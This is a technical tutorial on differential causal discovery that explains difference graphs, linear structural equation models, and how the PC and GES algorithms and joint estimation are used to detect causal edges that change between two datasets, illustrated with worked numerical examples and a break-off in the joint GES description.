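# Differential causal discovery: learning which causal edges differ between two datasets

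## Defining a changed edge: causal graphs, structural equations and the difference graph

Differential causal discovery is the task of finding which direct causal links among a set of variables differ between two datasets. The datasets cover the same variables under two conditions, such as healthy and diseased tissue, or a computer system before and during an outage. The result is a list of changed links, such as "gene 12 acts on gene 40 in the tumour but not in normal tissue". Ordinary causal discovery has the broader goal of recovering every causal link in a system from measurements.

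The question of which edges change came mostly from biology. Shojaie (2020), in *Differential Network Analysis*, reviews work that links changes in gene, protein and metabolite networks to the onset and progression of disease, and changes in brain connectivity to neurodegenerative disease. Most of that work compares undirected networks, which show that two genes vary together but not which one acts on the other. Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Estimation of Differences in Causal Graphs*, argued that undirected networks are often not enough, because biologists need a directed network to predict what knocking out a particular gene would do. They estimated only the difference between networks because a gene network can be large and dense, with hub genes connected to many others, while two states of the same cell may differ in only a few links.

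Engineers meet the same problem in fault diagnosis. Ruer, Loranchet and colleagues (2026), in *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data*, compare a system's normal regime with its anomalous one to locate the component whose behaviour changed. One can also compare a language model with its fine-tuned version (the same network after further training on a narrower set of examples) to learn which internal dependencies the extra training changed, rather than how the whole network works.

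There are two broad ways to find which causal edges differ between two datasets. Separate estimation learns one causal graph per dataset and then subtracts one from the other. Direct estimation looks for the difference without first learning either full graph. Both need a precise definition of a changed edge.

### Causal graphs and linear models

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between them, where an arrow from i to j means that i directly affects j. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the dataset. If i affects j only through another measured variable, there is no arrow from i to j. The graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows.

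The graph tells which effects exist but not how large they are. For sizes, most work on causal differences uses a linear structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$X = B^{T}X + \epsilon$$

where the entry $B_{ij}$ of the weight matrix is the strength of the arrow from i to j (zero if there is no arrow) and the noise term $\epsilon_j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$. The restriction to linear models is a real one, but it buys a clear definition. In a linear model the direct effect of i on j is a single number, and two numbers are easy to compare. In a general nonlinear model, as Bystrova and Devijver (2026), in *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting*, point out, the direct effect of one variable can depend on the values of the others, so that it is less obvious what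 "the same effect" would mean.

A three-variable example will serve throughout. In dataset 1,

$$A = \text{noise}, \qquad B = 0.8A + \text{noise}, \qquad C = 0.5B + \text{noise}$$

and the three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. (The letter B does double duty here. With two subscripts it is an entry of the weight matrix, and alone it is the middle variable.) So $B_{AB} = 0.8$, $B_{BC} = 0.5$ and every other weight is zero. If someone pushes A up by one unit from outside, B rises by 0.8 on average and C by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the same person also holds B fixed, moving A does nothing to C, and this is what the absence of an arrow from A to C means.

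### What one dataset reveals about its graph

An analyst has the measurements but not the equations. A rule called d-separation links the two by identifying, from a graph, which variables must be independent once others are known.

A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A variable on the path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it. A set of known variables blocks the path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. A set that blocks every path between two variables d-separates them, and the causal Markov condition then implies that they are independent given the set.

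Dataset 1 has one path between A and C, A → B → C, and B is a non-collider on it. The path is open when we condition on nothing, and A and C have covariance 0.4. Conditioning on B closes the path. B has variance 1.64 and covariances of 0.8 with A and 0.82 with C, so the covariance between A and C after adjusting for B is 0.4 − (0.8 × 0.82)/1.64 = 0.

Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, can make independent causes dependent. Suppose a power cut and a disk failure are independent and either can take a server down. Once we know the server is down, ruling out the power cut makes the disk failure more likely.

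These independences only partly determine the graph. A graph's skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads, which for dataset 1 is A – B – C. Two graphs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures, meaning colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. All graphs that share both form an equivalence class. The class of dataset 1 has three members: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. The remaining way to orient the skeleton, A → B ← C, has a v-structure and implies that A and C are independent until B is known.

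With Gaussian noise, no amount of data can distinguish the model behind dataset 1 from one that runs backwards. The backward model starts with C at variance 1.41, then sets B = 0.58C plus noise of variance 1.16 and A = 0.49B plus noise of variance 0.61. Up to rounding, it gives the same joint distribution as dataset 1. An analyst who knew from outside the data that all three noise variances were equal could rule out the backward model, since it needs unequal ones. The two models could also be distinguished if the noise were non-Gaussian.

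Going from data to graph takes two further assumptions.

*Faithfulness*, the converse of the Markov condition, means that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph, and none comes from effects that happen to cancel. Dataset 1 is faithful because the graph implies its one independence (A and C given B). Without faithfulness, the analyst could not rule out graphs with superfluous arrows. For example, a graph with all three arrows can also produce dataset 1 if the weight from A to C is zero. Under both conditions, finding the equivalence class is the same as finding the graphs with the fewest arrows that can generate the distribution. This reformulation appears in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025).

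*Causal sufficiency* means that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. In an example from Shojaie's review, two otherwise unconnected variables share a common cause that has correlation 0.8 with each of them. The two variables therefore have correlation 0.64 with each other, and adjusting for the common cause reduces this correlation to zero. If the common cause is unmeasured, that adjustment is impossible, and the two variables look as if one acted on the other.

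### The difference graph

Let $B^{(1)}$ and $B^{(2)}$ be the weight matrices behind the two datasets. The difference graph, as Wang and colleagues define it, has the same variables and contains

$$i \to j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad B^{(1)}_{ij} \neq B^{(2)}_{ij}.$$

The difference graph therefore contains an arrow if the effect is present in only one dataset, or if it is present in both at different strengths.

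The running example has four variants of dataset 2. In each, only the equation for C changes. A and B behave exactly as in dataset 1, and all noise variances stay at 1.

| Variant | Equation for C in dataset 2 | What changed | True difference graph | Total effect of A on C (0.4 in dataset 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C = 0.4A + 0.5B + noise | A → C appears at +0.4 | A → C | 0.8 |
| 2 | C = −0.4A + 0.5B + noise | A → C appears at −0.4 | A → C | 0 |
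| 3 | C = 0.9B + noise | B → C rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | B → C | 0.72 |
| 4 | C = 2.0B + noise | B → C rises from 0.5 to 2.0 | B → C | 1.6 |

The difference graph doesn't record the sign or size of a change. Variants 1 and 2 have the same difference graph, although A's total influence on C doubles in variant 1 and falls to zero in variant 2. The difference graph is also symmetric in the two datasets. Swapping the dataset labels in variant 1 makes the arrow from A to C disappear instead of appear, but the difference graph is still A → C. In addition to the easier variants 1 and 3, the example includes variants 2 and 4 because their weights produce cancellations that defeat some of the methods.

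So far, an edge can change by appearing, disappearing or changing weight. A variable's distribution can also change when no edge does. For example, if every weight stays as it was in dataset 1 but the variance of C's noise rises from 1 to 2, C varies more. B's effect on C is unchanged, and the difference graph is empty.

Any change in how a variable depends on its direct causes, or in its noise, is usually called a mechanism shift. *iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) defines a variable as shifted when its distribution given its parents differs between datasets. By this definition, C is shifted in all four variants and in the noise-only case. A changed edge into a variable always implies a mechanism shift, but a mechanism can also shift without a changed edge, as in the noise-only case.

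Papers define "difference graph" differently, which makes results easy to misread. Chen and colleagues work with nonlinear models, where there is no single weight to compare, and their difference graph contains only edges that exist in one dataset and not in another. In one of their examples, a variable depends on its parent through quite different nonlinear functions in the two datasets. They mark the variable as shifted and draw no edge. By that convention, variants 3 and 4 would have a shifted variable C and an empty difference graph. From here on, "difference graph" has the wider meaning used by Wang and colleagues, which also includes edges whose weights change.

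Ruer and colleagues make the same distinction for fault diagnosis. They call a variable an "effect-defying" root cause if a weight into it changes and a "noise-defying" one if its noise distribution changes, and they use difference graphs to look for the effect-defying kind. An arrow in the difference graph always points to the variable whose equation changed, so that variable is the suspected root cause. If the analysis finds a changed edge but cannot determine its direction, either of the two variables it connects may be the root cause.

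Their test on monitoring data from a message-processing pipeline shows why the split is useful. The data have eight time series, with 1,000 observations from normal running and 100 from the failure, and system experts had named two root causes. One is the preprocessing of messages. None of the other seven series causes it, so it has no incoming arrow that could change, and one should not expect a difference graph to flag it. The other is the component that writes to the search database. The four algorithms that Ruer and colleagues propose all flagged this component, along with three false positives. They also adapted two other difference-graph methods for comparison. One found no root cause, and the other flagged seven of the eight series. This is modest evidence because it comes from one dataset, and the belief that the database writer is an effect-defying cause rests partly on the output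 of an earlier algorithm.

The definition uses weights, although correlations are much easier to compute, because the correlation between two variables can change when the effect of one on the other does not. In the noise-only case above, the correlation between B and C drops from 0.54 to 0.41 while the effect of B on C stays at 0.5. Bystrova and Devijver give an example in which the noise does not change either. X and Z are independent causes of Y, and only the effect of Z changes. If X, Z and the noise all have variance 1 and the effect of X is fixed at 1, raising the effect of Z from 1 to 2 lowers the correlation between X and Y from 0.58 to 0.41. Comparing correlations would wrongly suggest that X → Y had changed. Mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, has the same defect.

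Unmeasured variables can also make unchanged edges look changed, even when the comparison uses regression weights. Suppose dataset 2 has the same direct effects as dataset 1, but a hidden variable of variance 1 also affects both B and C with weight 1. Regressing C on A and B gives weights 0 and 0.5 in dataset 1, and −0.4 and 1.0 in dataset 2, although neither direct effect has changed. Wang and colleagues assume causal sufficiency for their proofs, but note that the proofs extend to hidden variables whose weights and noise are the same in both datasets. This example violates even that weaker condition because the hidden variable acts only in dataset 2.

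Data identify each causal graph only up to its equivalence class, and the difference graph inherits some of this ambiguity, so Wang and colleagues aim for its skeleton plus whichever arrowheads they can justify. But the difference graph can be easier to identify than the individual graphs. *Identifying Causal Changes Between Linear Structural Equation Models* (Malik, Bello and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which the data determine the whole difference graph even for Gaussian models with unequal noise variances, where neither individual graph is recoverable.

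### What a missing arrow means

Bystrova and Devijver stress that a missing arrow from i to j in a difference graph means no change in the direct effect, whereas in an ordinary causal graph it means no direct effect. You therefore cannot tell from the difference graph alone whether a missing arrow stands for a strong, stable effect or an absent one. In Variant 3, for example, the difference graph contains only B → C. It omits A → B because the weight is 0.8 in both datasets, and A → C because the weight is zero in both.

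One therefore cannot treat a difference graph as a small causal graph and apply d-separation to it. In variant 3, A has no arrows in the difference graph. In a causal graph, this would imply that A is independent of C, but A and C are correlated in both datasets. The missing arrows also do not show that the relation between A and C is stable. The effect of A on C runs entirely through B, and it rises from 0.4 to 0.72 because the edge from B to C changed. A doctor who could intervene on A would want to know this, but finding it out requires combining the difference graph with knowledge of at least one of the full graphs.

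### The shared order

Since a causal graph has no loops, we can always list its variables with causes before effects, which is called a topological order. A graph can have more than one such order, as the definition in *Ordering-based Causal Discovery via Generalized Score Matching* (2026) makes explicit. The graph for dataset 1 allows only A, B, C, but a graph with just the arrows A → B and A → C would also allow A, C, B.

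Most direct estimation methods assume a shared order, meaning that at least one ordering of the variables fits both graphs. Wang and colleagues make this assumption, as do Ghoshal and Honorio (2019) in *Direct Estimation of Difference Between Structural Equation Models in High Dimensions*. All four variants of the running example satisfy it with the order A, B, C.

Assuming a shared causal order mainly rules out reversed arrows. If B caused C in dataset 1 and C caused B in dataset 2, the weights in both directions would differ between the datasets, and the difference graph would contain a loop between B and C. The assumption also rules out some cases where no single arrow reverses. If the only arrow in dataset 2 ran from C to A, it might not reverse any arrow in dataset 1, but A would have to come before C in dataset 1 and after it in dataset 2. With a shared order, the difference graph can't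 have loops.

Bystrova and Devijver reach the same restriction differently. They assume one underlying causal model, from which each dataset arises through interventions that may alter or delete arrows but never add any. This still allows variants 1 and 2, where an arrow appears, because the underlying model can contain A → C and an intervention can have deleted it in dataset 1. Ruer and colleagues make a stricter assumption that would rule out both variants. For two of their four algorithms, they require that the anomalous regime have no arrow that the normal regime lacks, on the grounds that faults more often modify existing mechanisms than create new ones.

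Whether a shared order is plausible depends on the setting. For genes, Wang and colleagues argue that interactions may appear, vanish or change strength between conditions, but that a gene upstream in a pathway does not generally end up downstream. In time series, much of the assumption holds automatically because an arrow from an earlier moment to a later one cannot reverse, so only effects within a single time step are in doubt. In other settings, the assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the system. Wang and colleagues left comparisons without a shared order to future work in 2018, and eight years later Bystrova and Devijver still describe relaxing the assumption as a challenging problem.

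Assuming that a shared order exists is also much weaker than knowing it. An analyst who knew that the order was A, B, C could regress each variable on those before it, once per dataset, and compare the coefficients. In variant 1, regressing C on A and B gives A a weight of 0 in dataset 1 and 0.4 in dataset 2, and gives B a weight of 0.5 in both. This correctly shows that the edge from A to C changed and the edge from B to C did not, without a search over graphs. Methods for learning causal differences exist because the analyst usually doesn't know the order and has to either work without it or recover enough of it from the data.

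## Learning two graphs with independence tests and subtracting them

Separate estimation, which learns one graph per dataset and then subtracts, can use any algorithm that learns a single graph. A common choice is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. PC uses conditional independence tests and doesn't need to know the order of the variables. Because it handles one dataset at a time, the two graphs don't need to share an order either.

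### The PC algorithm

Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, divide PC into three steps.

Step 1 finds the skeleton. PC starts from the complete graph, in which a line joins every pair of variables. It tests every pair for unconditional independence and deletes the line between any two variables it finds independent. It then tests the pairs that are still joined for independence given one other variable, then given two, and so on, choosing the conditioning variables from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. Whenever PC deletes a line, it records the set of variables that made the pair independent, called the pair's separating set. The step ends when no variable has enough neighbours left to form a larger conditioning set.

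Conditioning only on neighbours greatly reduces the number of tests PC runs. With 100 variables, an exhaustive search would have 2⁹⁸ possible conditioning sets for each pair. PC can skip most of them because, if no arrow joins two variables in a causal graph, the parents of one of them d-separate the pair. As long as PC has made no mistakes, a variable's parents are still among its neighbours, so PC will find a set that separates the pair.

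Step 2 finds the colliders. PC looks for triples i – k – j in which i and j have no line between them. If k is not in the separating set of i and j, PC orients the triple as i → k ← j. By d-separation, if k were a non-collider, only a set containing k could block the path, so a separating set without k means that k is a collider.

Step 3 applies three rules to the remaining lines until none of them applies any more:

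- If i → k – j and no line joins i and j, orient k → j. The opposite direction would create a collider that step 2 would already have found.
- If i → k → j and a line joins i and j, orient i → j. The opposite direction would create a loop.
- If i – k → j and i – l → j, no line joins k and l, and a line joins i and j, orient i → j. The opposite direction would force either a loop or a new collider at i.

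We can illustrate these steps by adding an alert to the server example from the previous section. The alert usually goes off when the server is down. The power cut and the disk failure are independent, so PC deletes the line between them and records an empty separating set. It deletes the lines between both causes and the alert after conditioning on the server's state. The server's state is not in the separating set of the two causes, so step 2 orients the lines from both causes into the server's state. Step 3 then orients the line from the server's state to the alert.

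PC outputs a graph that represents an equivalence class, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every graph in the class and a plain line where its direction differs. Colombo and Maathuis restate the theorem that this output is correct if the data are faithful to the true graph and the tests never err. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists all the assumptions: the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency and correct test decisions.

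With real data, the analyst chooses the significance level of each test. PC keeps a line only if every test on that pair rejects independence, so a lower level tends to give a sparser graph. According to Wang and colleagues, the number of tests grows roughly as the number of variables raised to the power of the largest number of neighbours. PC can therefore handle thousands of variables if each has few neighbours, but it struggles with the hub genes that led Wang and colleagues to look for another approach.

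### Subtracting skeletons and arrows

Wang and colleagues compared their own method with separate estimation, in which they subtracted the two estimated graphs in two ways. The skeleton of the difference graph consisted of the edges that appeared in only one estimated skeleton. Its arrows were the edges that were directed in one estimated class and absent from the other.

An arrow may appear in only one of the learned graphs even when the causal effect is the same in both datasets. Suppose X → Y is the only arrow in dataset 1, and dataset 2 adds Z → Y. PC leaves X – Y undirected in dataset 1 because no independence test can tell its two directions apart, but it orients X → Y in dataset 2 because Y is now a collider. A program that compares lists of arrows would report X → Y as a difference, although the effect of X on Y has not changed. A safer rule counts an arrow as changed only if the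 other graph has no line between the two variables or has an arrow pointing the opposite way.

We can run the whole procedure by hand on the three-variable example, assuming perfect tests. For Gaussian data, two variables are independent given a third exactly when their covariance is zero after adjusting for the third. The table lists every covariance that PC might check.

| Pair tested | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2, variant 1 | Dataset 2, variant 3 |
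|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| B and C | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| A and B given C | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| A and C given B | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B and C given A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Resulting skeleton | A – B – C | all three lines | A – B – C |

In dataset 1, PC removes the line between A and C after conditioning on B. The separating set contains B, so B is not a collider. Step 3 can only orient lines using existing arrows, and there are none, so PC returns A – B – C without arrowheads.

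In variant 1, dataset 2 has no independences, so PC keeps all three edges. Subtracting the skeletons leaves A – C, which is the correct edge. But PC doesn't orient any edges in either dataset, so the direction of A – C remains unknown.

In variant 3, both skeletons are A – B – C and the difference is empty, although the effect of B on C has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. Variant 4 gives the same empty result with an even larger change. (Variant 2 violates faithfulness, so PC's guarantee doesn't apply to it.)

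More data would not help with variants 3 and 4. Conditional independences depend on whether an effect is zero, so a change from one non-zero weight to another does not change the equivalence class. In the table, the covariance of B and C given A goes from 0.50 to 0.90, but PC only checks whether each number is zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that subtraction can find edges that appear or disappear, but not edges whose weights change. One also cannot simply attach weights to the class afterwards, because its members have different weights, as the forward and backward models of dataset 1 do.

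### How errors add up

Real tests make mistakes, and subtraction collects the mistakes from both graphs. Consider an edge that is present in both datasets, and let q be the probability of finding it in each one. Subtraction reports the edge as changed if the algorithm finds it in one dataset and misses it in the other, which happens with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

For q = 0.95 this is 0.095, nearly twice the rate at which a single graph misses the edge.

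Suppose there are 100 variables, with 200 edges that are the same in both datasets and 10 that exist in only one. Suppose also that a single test decides each pair in each dataset, with power 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. A shared edge looks changed if the test detects it in only one dataset, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so about 19 of the 200 shared edges look changed. The 100 variables form 4,950 pairs, of which 4,740 have no edge in either dataset. Each of these looks changed with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, which adds about 94 false differences. The analyst also finds about 9 of the 10 real differences. The final list has about 122 entries, and more than nine in ten are wrong, even though each learned graph contains about 95% of the true edges.

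A stricter significance level doesn't solve the problem. The next table shows results for different levels, with the effects and sample sizes fixed. We assume that the test statistics are normal and all edges are equally strong.

| Significance level | Power | False differences from shared edges | False differences from non-edges | Real changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 5 | 450 | 9 |
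| 0.01 | 0.95 | 19 | 94 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.82 | 58 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.63 | 93 | 1 | 6 |

A stricter significance level removes false differences among the non-edges but adds them among the shared edges, because the tests miss more real edges. The total number of false differences never falls below about 64. *Network Differential Connectivity Analysis* (Zhao, Ottinger and colleagues, 2019) explains the underlying problem for undirected networks. A test on a single network controls the probability of detecting an edge that isn't there. The false-positive rate for a difference also depends on the test's power to detect real edges, which the significance level doesn't control. Shojaie makes the same point with confidence intervals. The interval for an edge may include zero in one network and exclude it in the other just because power is low.

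The calculation assumes one test per pair, but PC tests most pairs more than once and keeps an edge only if every test finds dependence. If each real edge faced five independent tests with power 0.95, PC would keep it with probability 0.77, and about 70 shared edges would look changed instead of 19. The real number would be lower than 70 because tests on the same pair are correlated. Repeated testing also gives PC more chances to remove a false edge, so fewer than 94 non-edges should look changed.

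The calculation also uses the same power for every shared edge. Suppose instead that 190 of the 200 edges are so strong that PC always finds them and 10 are so weak that it never does. The average power is still 0.95, but no shared edge looks changed, because PC misses the same 10 edges in both datasets. Subtraction goes wrong mainly on edges of moderate strength, which PC finds in some samples and misses in others.

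Finally, one error in PC can cause others, because a wrong deletion changes which tests PC runs later. Colombo and Maathuis give an example with five variables in which the data wrongly suggest that the third and fourth are independent. If PC deletes that line early, the third variable is no longer a neighbour of the fourth. PC then never runs the test that would have separated the second variable from the fourth, so it wrongly keeps the line between them. In another example, one false finding of independence puts the wrong variable in a separating set, and step 2 orients a collider that doesn't exist. An analyst who subtracted arrows could then report a reversal that never happened.

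The order in which the data file lists the variables affects which errors spread. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, using 25 random orders. Each run gave a skeleton of about 5,000 edges, of which only about 1,500 appeared under every order and about 2,000 appeared in at most half of the runs. Running PC twice on this dataset, with the columns shuffled in between, could therefore produce many apparent edge changes. This is an extreme case, with 85 times as many genes as samples, and Colombo and Maathuis found the problem to be minor when there are few variables.

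They also offer a partial fix, PC-stable, which updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all tests that condition on a given number of variables. The skeleton no longer depends on the order of the variables, which makes this the better version for subtracting skeletons. PC-stable doesn't make the tests more accurate, though. In the five-variable example, it avoids the second error but still deletes the line between the third and fourth variables.

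### Testing coefficients on the union of the two graphs

There is a simple repair that detects changed weights and also deals with most of the missed edges. Instead of subtracting the two graphs, the analyst takes their union, which contains every arrow found in either dataset. The next step is to regress each variable on its parents in the union graph, once per dataset, and test whether each coefficient is the same in both. With estimates $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$ and standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, a basic test statistic is

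$$z = \frac{\hat b_1 - \hat b_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}.$$

The union of a variable's parents in the two datasets is the right set of regressors because the weights in a linear model equal the regression coefficients when the regression includes all the parents. An extra regressor that comes earlier in the causal order does no harm, since its true coefficient is zero. In the proof for their direct method, Wang and colleagues likewise use the fact that if the weight from i to j is the same in both datasets, regressing j on this union gives i the same coefficient in both.

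In variant 3, the union graph is A – B – C. If the analyst reads it as A → B → C, regressing C on B gives a coefficient of 0.5 in dataset 1 and 0.9 in dataset 2, and regressing B on A gives 0.8 in both. The test therefore detects the change in B → C, which subtraction missed.

The repair also reduces false differences in the 100-variable calculation. A shared edge is now left out of the union only if the tests miss it in both datasets, which happens to 0.25% of shared edges. The equality test, applied to the rest at the 0.01 level, wrongly flags about 2 of the 200 shared edges, down from 19. The 94 non-edges that entered the union by mistake would add about one more false difference, provided that the equality test uses fresh data.

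If the equality test uses the same data, it flags many more non-edges. A non-edge enters the union because its coefficient happened to look large in one dataset, and the same accident makes the two coefficients look different. When the datasets are the same size and both tests use the same coefficient, the equality test flags about 23% of these pairs instead of 1%, or about 22 of the 94.

Zhao and colleagues face the same difficulty in a two-step method for undirected networks. They first estimate which neighbours a variable has in both networks, and then test whether it has any others. If the estimate includes all the true common neighbours, any further neighbour must belong to only one network, so the variable's connections have changed. To avoid using the data twice, they suggest splitting the sample and using one part for each step. However, *Methods for differential network estimation*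 (2024) reports that the version without splitting had higher power and, surprisingly, also controlled false discoveries better. It attributes this to the method depending above all on including every true common neighbour. Half a sample presumably misses more of them. The result may not carry over to the union graph, where a missed shared edge doesn't automatically count as a difference, but it does suggest that splitting a small sample can do more harm than using the same data for both steps.

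Any mistake in the union graph also carries over into the repair. Suppose that in variant 1, PC misses the line between A and C in dataset 2. The union graph is then A – B – C, and the analyst regresses C on B alone. The coefficient is 0.50 in dataset 1 and 0.70 in dataset 2, because in dataset 2 it includes some of the effect of A, which was left out of the regression. The analyst reports that B → C changed, when the edge that changed was A → C.

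The edge directions also matter, and PC often cannot determine them. With perfect tests, the union graph in variant 1 has all three lines and no arrowheads. The correct order A, B, C gives one changed coefficient, for A → C. The reverse order C, B, A gives three: the coefficient for C → B moves from 0.58 to 0.60, the one for B → A falls from 0.49 to 0.33, and the one for C → A rises from 0 to 0.22. None of these three arrows exists in either dataset. So the analyst needs at least a rough causal order from outside the data, or should report only the changes that appear under every order the data allow. If the two estimated graphs disagree about a direction, the union graph can even contain a loop. No single order then fits it, although the repair, unlike plain subtraction, requires one.

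A related approach learns one graph for both datasets. Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026) do this in *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, which presents COAST, a method for choosing interventions that would move a system, such as a cell, from one state to another. If the two states plausibly share the same causal structure, they recommend learning one graph and fitting its coefficients separately in each state. In a test on melanoma cells, they learned one graph over 36 genes and fitted a model to 5,039 unperturbed cells. They then compared these cells with much smaller groups in which one gene was knocked out (170 cells in one case and 164 in another). COAST ranked the correct gene first in all three knockouts tested. This is encouraging for datasets of very different sizes, since a separate graph learned from 170 cells would be very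 noisy. But a knockout directly changes the level of a gene, which is easier to detect than a changed weight between two genes. Song, Mueller and Manatakis also chose the knockouts with the most data.

### When separate graphs are still the better choice

Despite these problems, an analyst should still learn two graphs if arrows may have reversed. Most direct methods rule out reversals by assuming a shared order, while separate estimation can reveal that one has occurred. Suppose dataset 1 comes from the usual chain and dataset 2 from A → B ← C. PC returns A – B – C for dataset 1 and orients both arrows for dataset 2. The skeletons are identical, but no graph in the first class has a collider at B, so at least one arrow must point in different directions in the two datasets. The analyst cannot tell which one from the data alone. If the analyst knows from timing or experiments that A comes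 before B, then dataset 1 must be A → B → C, and the reversed arrow is the one between B and C.

Separate estimation also makes sense if the two graphs differ a great deal, because direct methods gain their advantage from a small difference. In Wang and colleagues' method, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables involved in the change. With 30 such variables, each pair has 2²⁸, or about 270 million, possible conditioning sets. Song and colleagues also recommend a graph for each state when real rewiring is plausible, as when a cancer cell switches to a different lineage. They suggest estimating the two graphs either separately or jointly, which lets each estimate draw on both datasets.

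The remaining reason is that some questions need the full graphs. Song and colleagues predict what an intervention would do in each state by simulating it in a complete fitted model, which includes the unchanged mechanisms that a difference graph leaves out. *Causal reasoning in difference graphs* (2024) gives conditions under which a difference graph alone is enough to identify the total effect of one variable on another. It also notes that in many fields, experts could not draw the difference graph without knowing both causal graphs. An exception is a drug whose direct mechanism of action is well understood, because researchers can write down the expected changes even if the rest of the system is unknown.

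## Learning the graphs by score, one at a time or jointly

PC uses separate tests to decide on each edge. Score-based methods give every candidate graph a single score, its fit to the data minus a penalty for its edges, and search for the graph with the highest score. Scores are useful for comparing datasets because one can score two graphs together and penalize differences between them.

### The BIC score

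The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a linear Gaussian model it needs only one regression per variable. If $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is the variance left over after regressing variable j on its parents in the graph G, then with n observations, and leaving out a constant,

$$\text{BIC}(G) = -\frac{n}{2}\sum_j \ln \hat\sigma_j^2 \;-\; \frac{\ln n}{2}\times(\text{number of arrows in } G).$$

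Each arrow costs ½ ln n, so adding one raises the score only if it explains enough of the leftover variance.

In dataset 2 of variant 1, C = 0.4A + 0.5B + noise. Regressing C on B alone leaves a residual variance of 1.098, and regressing it on both A and B leaves 1. The regressions for A and B are the same with or without the edge A → C, so adding it improves the fit by (n/2) ln 1.098, or 0.0465 per observation.

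| Observations in dataset 2 | Gain in fit from A → C | Charge for the arrow | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.50 | without A → C |
| 40 | 1.86 | 1.84 | with A → C, barely |
| 100 | 4.65 | 2.30 | with A → C |
| 1,000 | 46.5 | 3.45 | with A → C |

The gain equals the penalty at about 40 observations. This calculation uses the true variances, but in a real sample of 40 the gain would fall below the penalty about half the time. The analyst needs roughly 160 observations for a 95% chance of adding the edge.

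For a single edge, BIC amounts to a test that becomes stricter as the sample grows. It includes the edge when the absolute value of the usual z statistic exceeds √(ln n), where n is the number of observations. This threshold corresponds to a significance level of about 0.055 at 40 observations and 0.009 at 1,000.

BIC cannot orient an edge if the data do not determine its direction. In dataset 1, the true graph leaves residual variances of 1, 1 and 1, and the backward graph C → B → A leaves 1.41, 1.16 and 0.61. Each set has a product of 1 (up to rounding), so the logarithms have the same sum and the two graphs get the same score. Chickering (2002), in *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures*, calls a scoring criterion score equivalent if it gives equivalent graphs the same score, and argues that it is often better to search among equivalence classes than among individual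 graphs.

### Greedy equivalence search

Greedy equivalence search (GES) does this, starting from the graph without edges. In the forward phase, it considers every class reachable by adding one arrow to some graph in the current class. GES then moves to the class with the highest score, as *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) describes, and repeats until no addition raises the score. The backward phase does the same with deletions.

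In dataset 2 of variant 1, GES first joins B and C, which gains 0.272 per observation, and then A and B, which gains 0.247. Joining A and C would have gained 0.207 at the start, but the path through B now accounts for most of their dependence, so joining them would gain only the 0.0465 in the table.

GES needs the backward phase because an edge added early can become unnecessary. Suppose X affects Y only through two intermediate variables, and all weights and noise variances are 1. X has a squared correlation of 0.57 with Y but only 0.50 with each intermediate variable, so GES joins X and Y directly before it has found the indirect paths. Once it has added the edges through both intermediate variables, the direct edge explains nothing more, and the backward phase removes it.

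Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that a two-phase search of this kind finds the right class in the limit of large samples. The proof assumes that the data are faithful to some graph and that the score is locally consistent. Local consistency requires the score to rise when a new edge captures a dependence that the graph does not yet represent (*Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, 2025). In finite samples, GES can get stuck. Some versions add a third phase that reverses edges, and *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) reports better speed and accuracy from a modified search.

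Subtracting two GES runs works as it does for PC, because both algorithms return an equivalence class, so it also misses the changed weights in variants 3 and 4. Testing coefficients on the union of the two graphs again fixes this.

### Scoring both graphs at once

Two separately scored graphs can also differ by chance. Suppose both datasets had the arrow A → C with weight 0.4, and 40 observations each. GES would find the arrow in each dataset with probability q of about 0.5, so subtracting one graph from the other would show a false change in about half of all comparisons (2q(1 − q)). With 160 observations each, about one comparison in ten would still show a false change.

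Wang, Segarra and Uhler (2018), in *High-Dimensional Joint Estimation of Multiple Directed Gaussian Graphical Models*, reduce this problem with joint GES. (Two of the three also worked on the direct method of Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues.) Joint GES has two steps:

1. Run GES once to find the union of all the graphs. For each candidate graph, fit the regressions separately in every dataset and add up the fits, weighted by sample size. Charge for an edge once, however many datasets use it.
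2. In each dataset, regress every variable on its parents in the union with the lasso, a regression that charges for the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets small ones to exactly zero. The coefficients that survive are the arrows of that dataset's graph.

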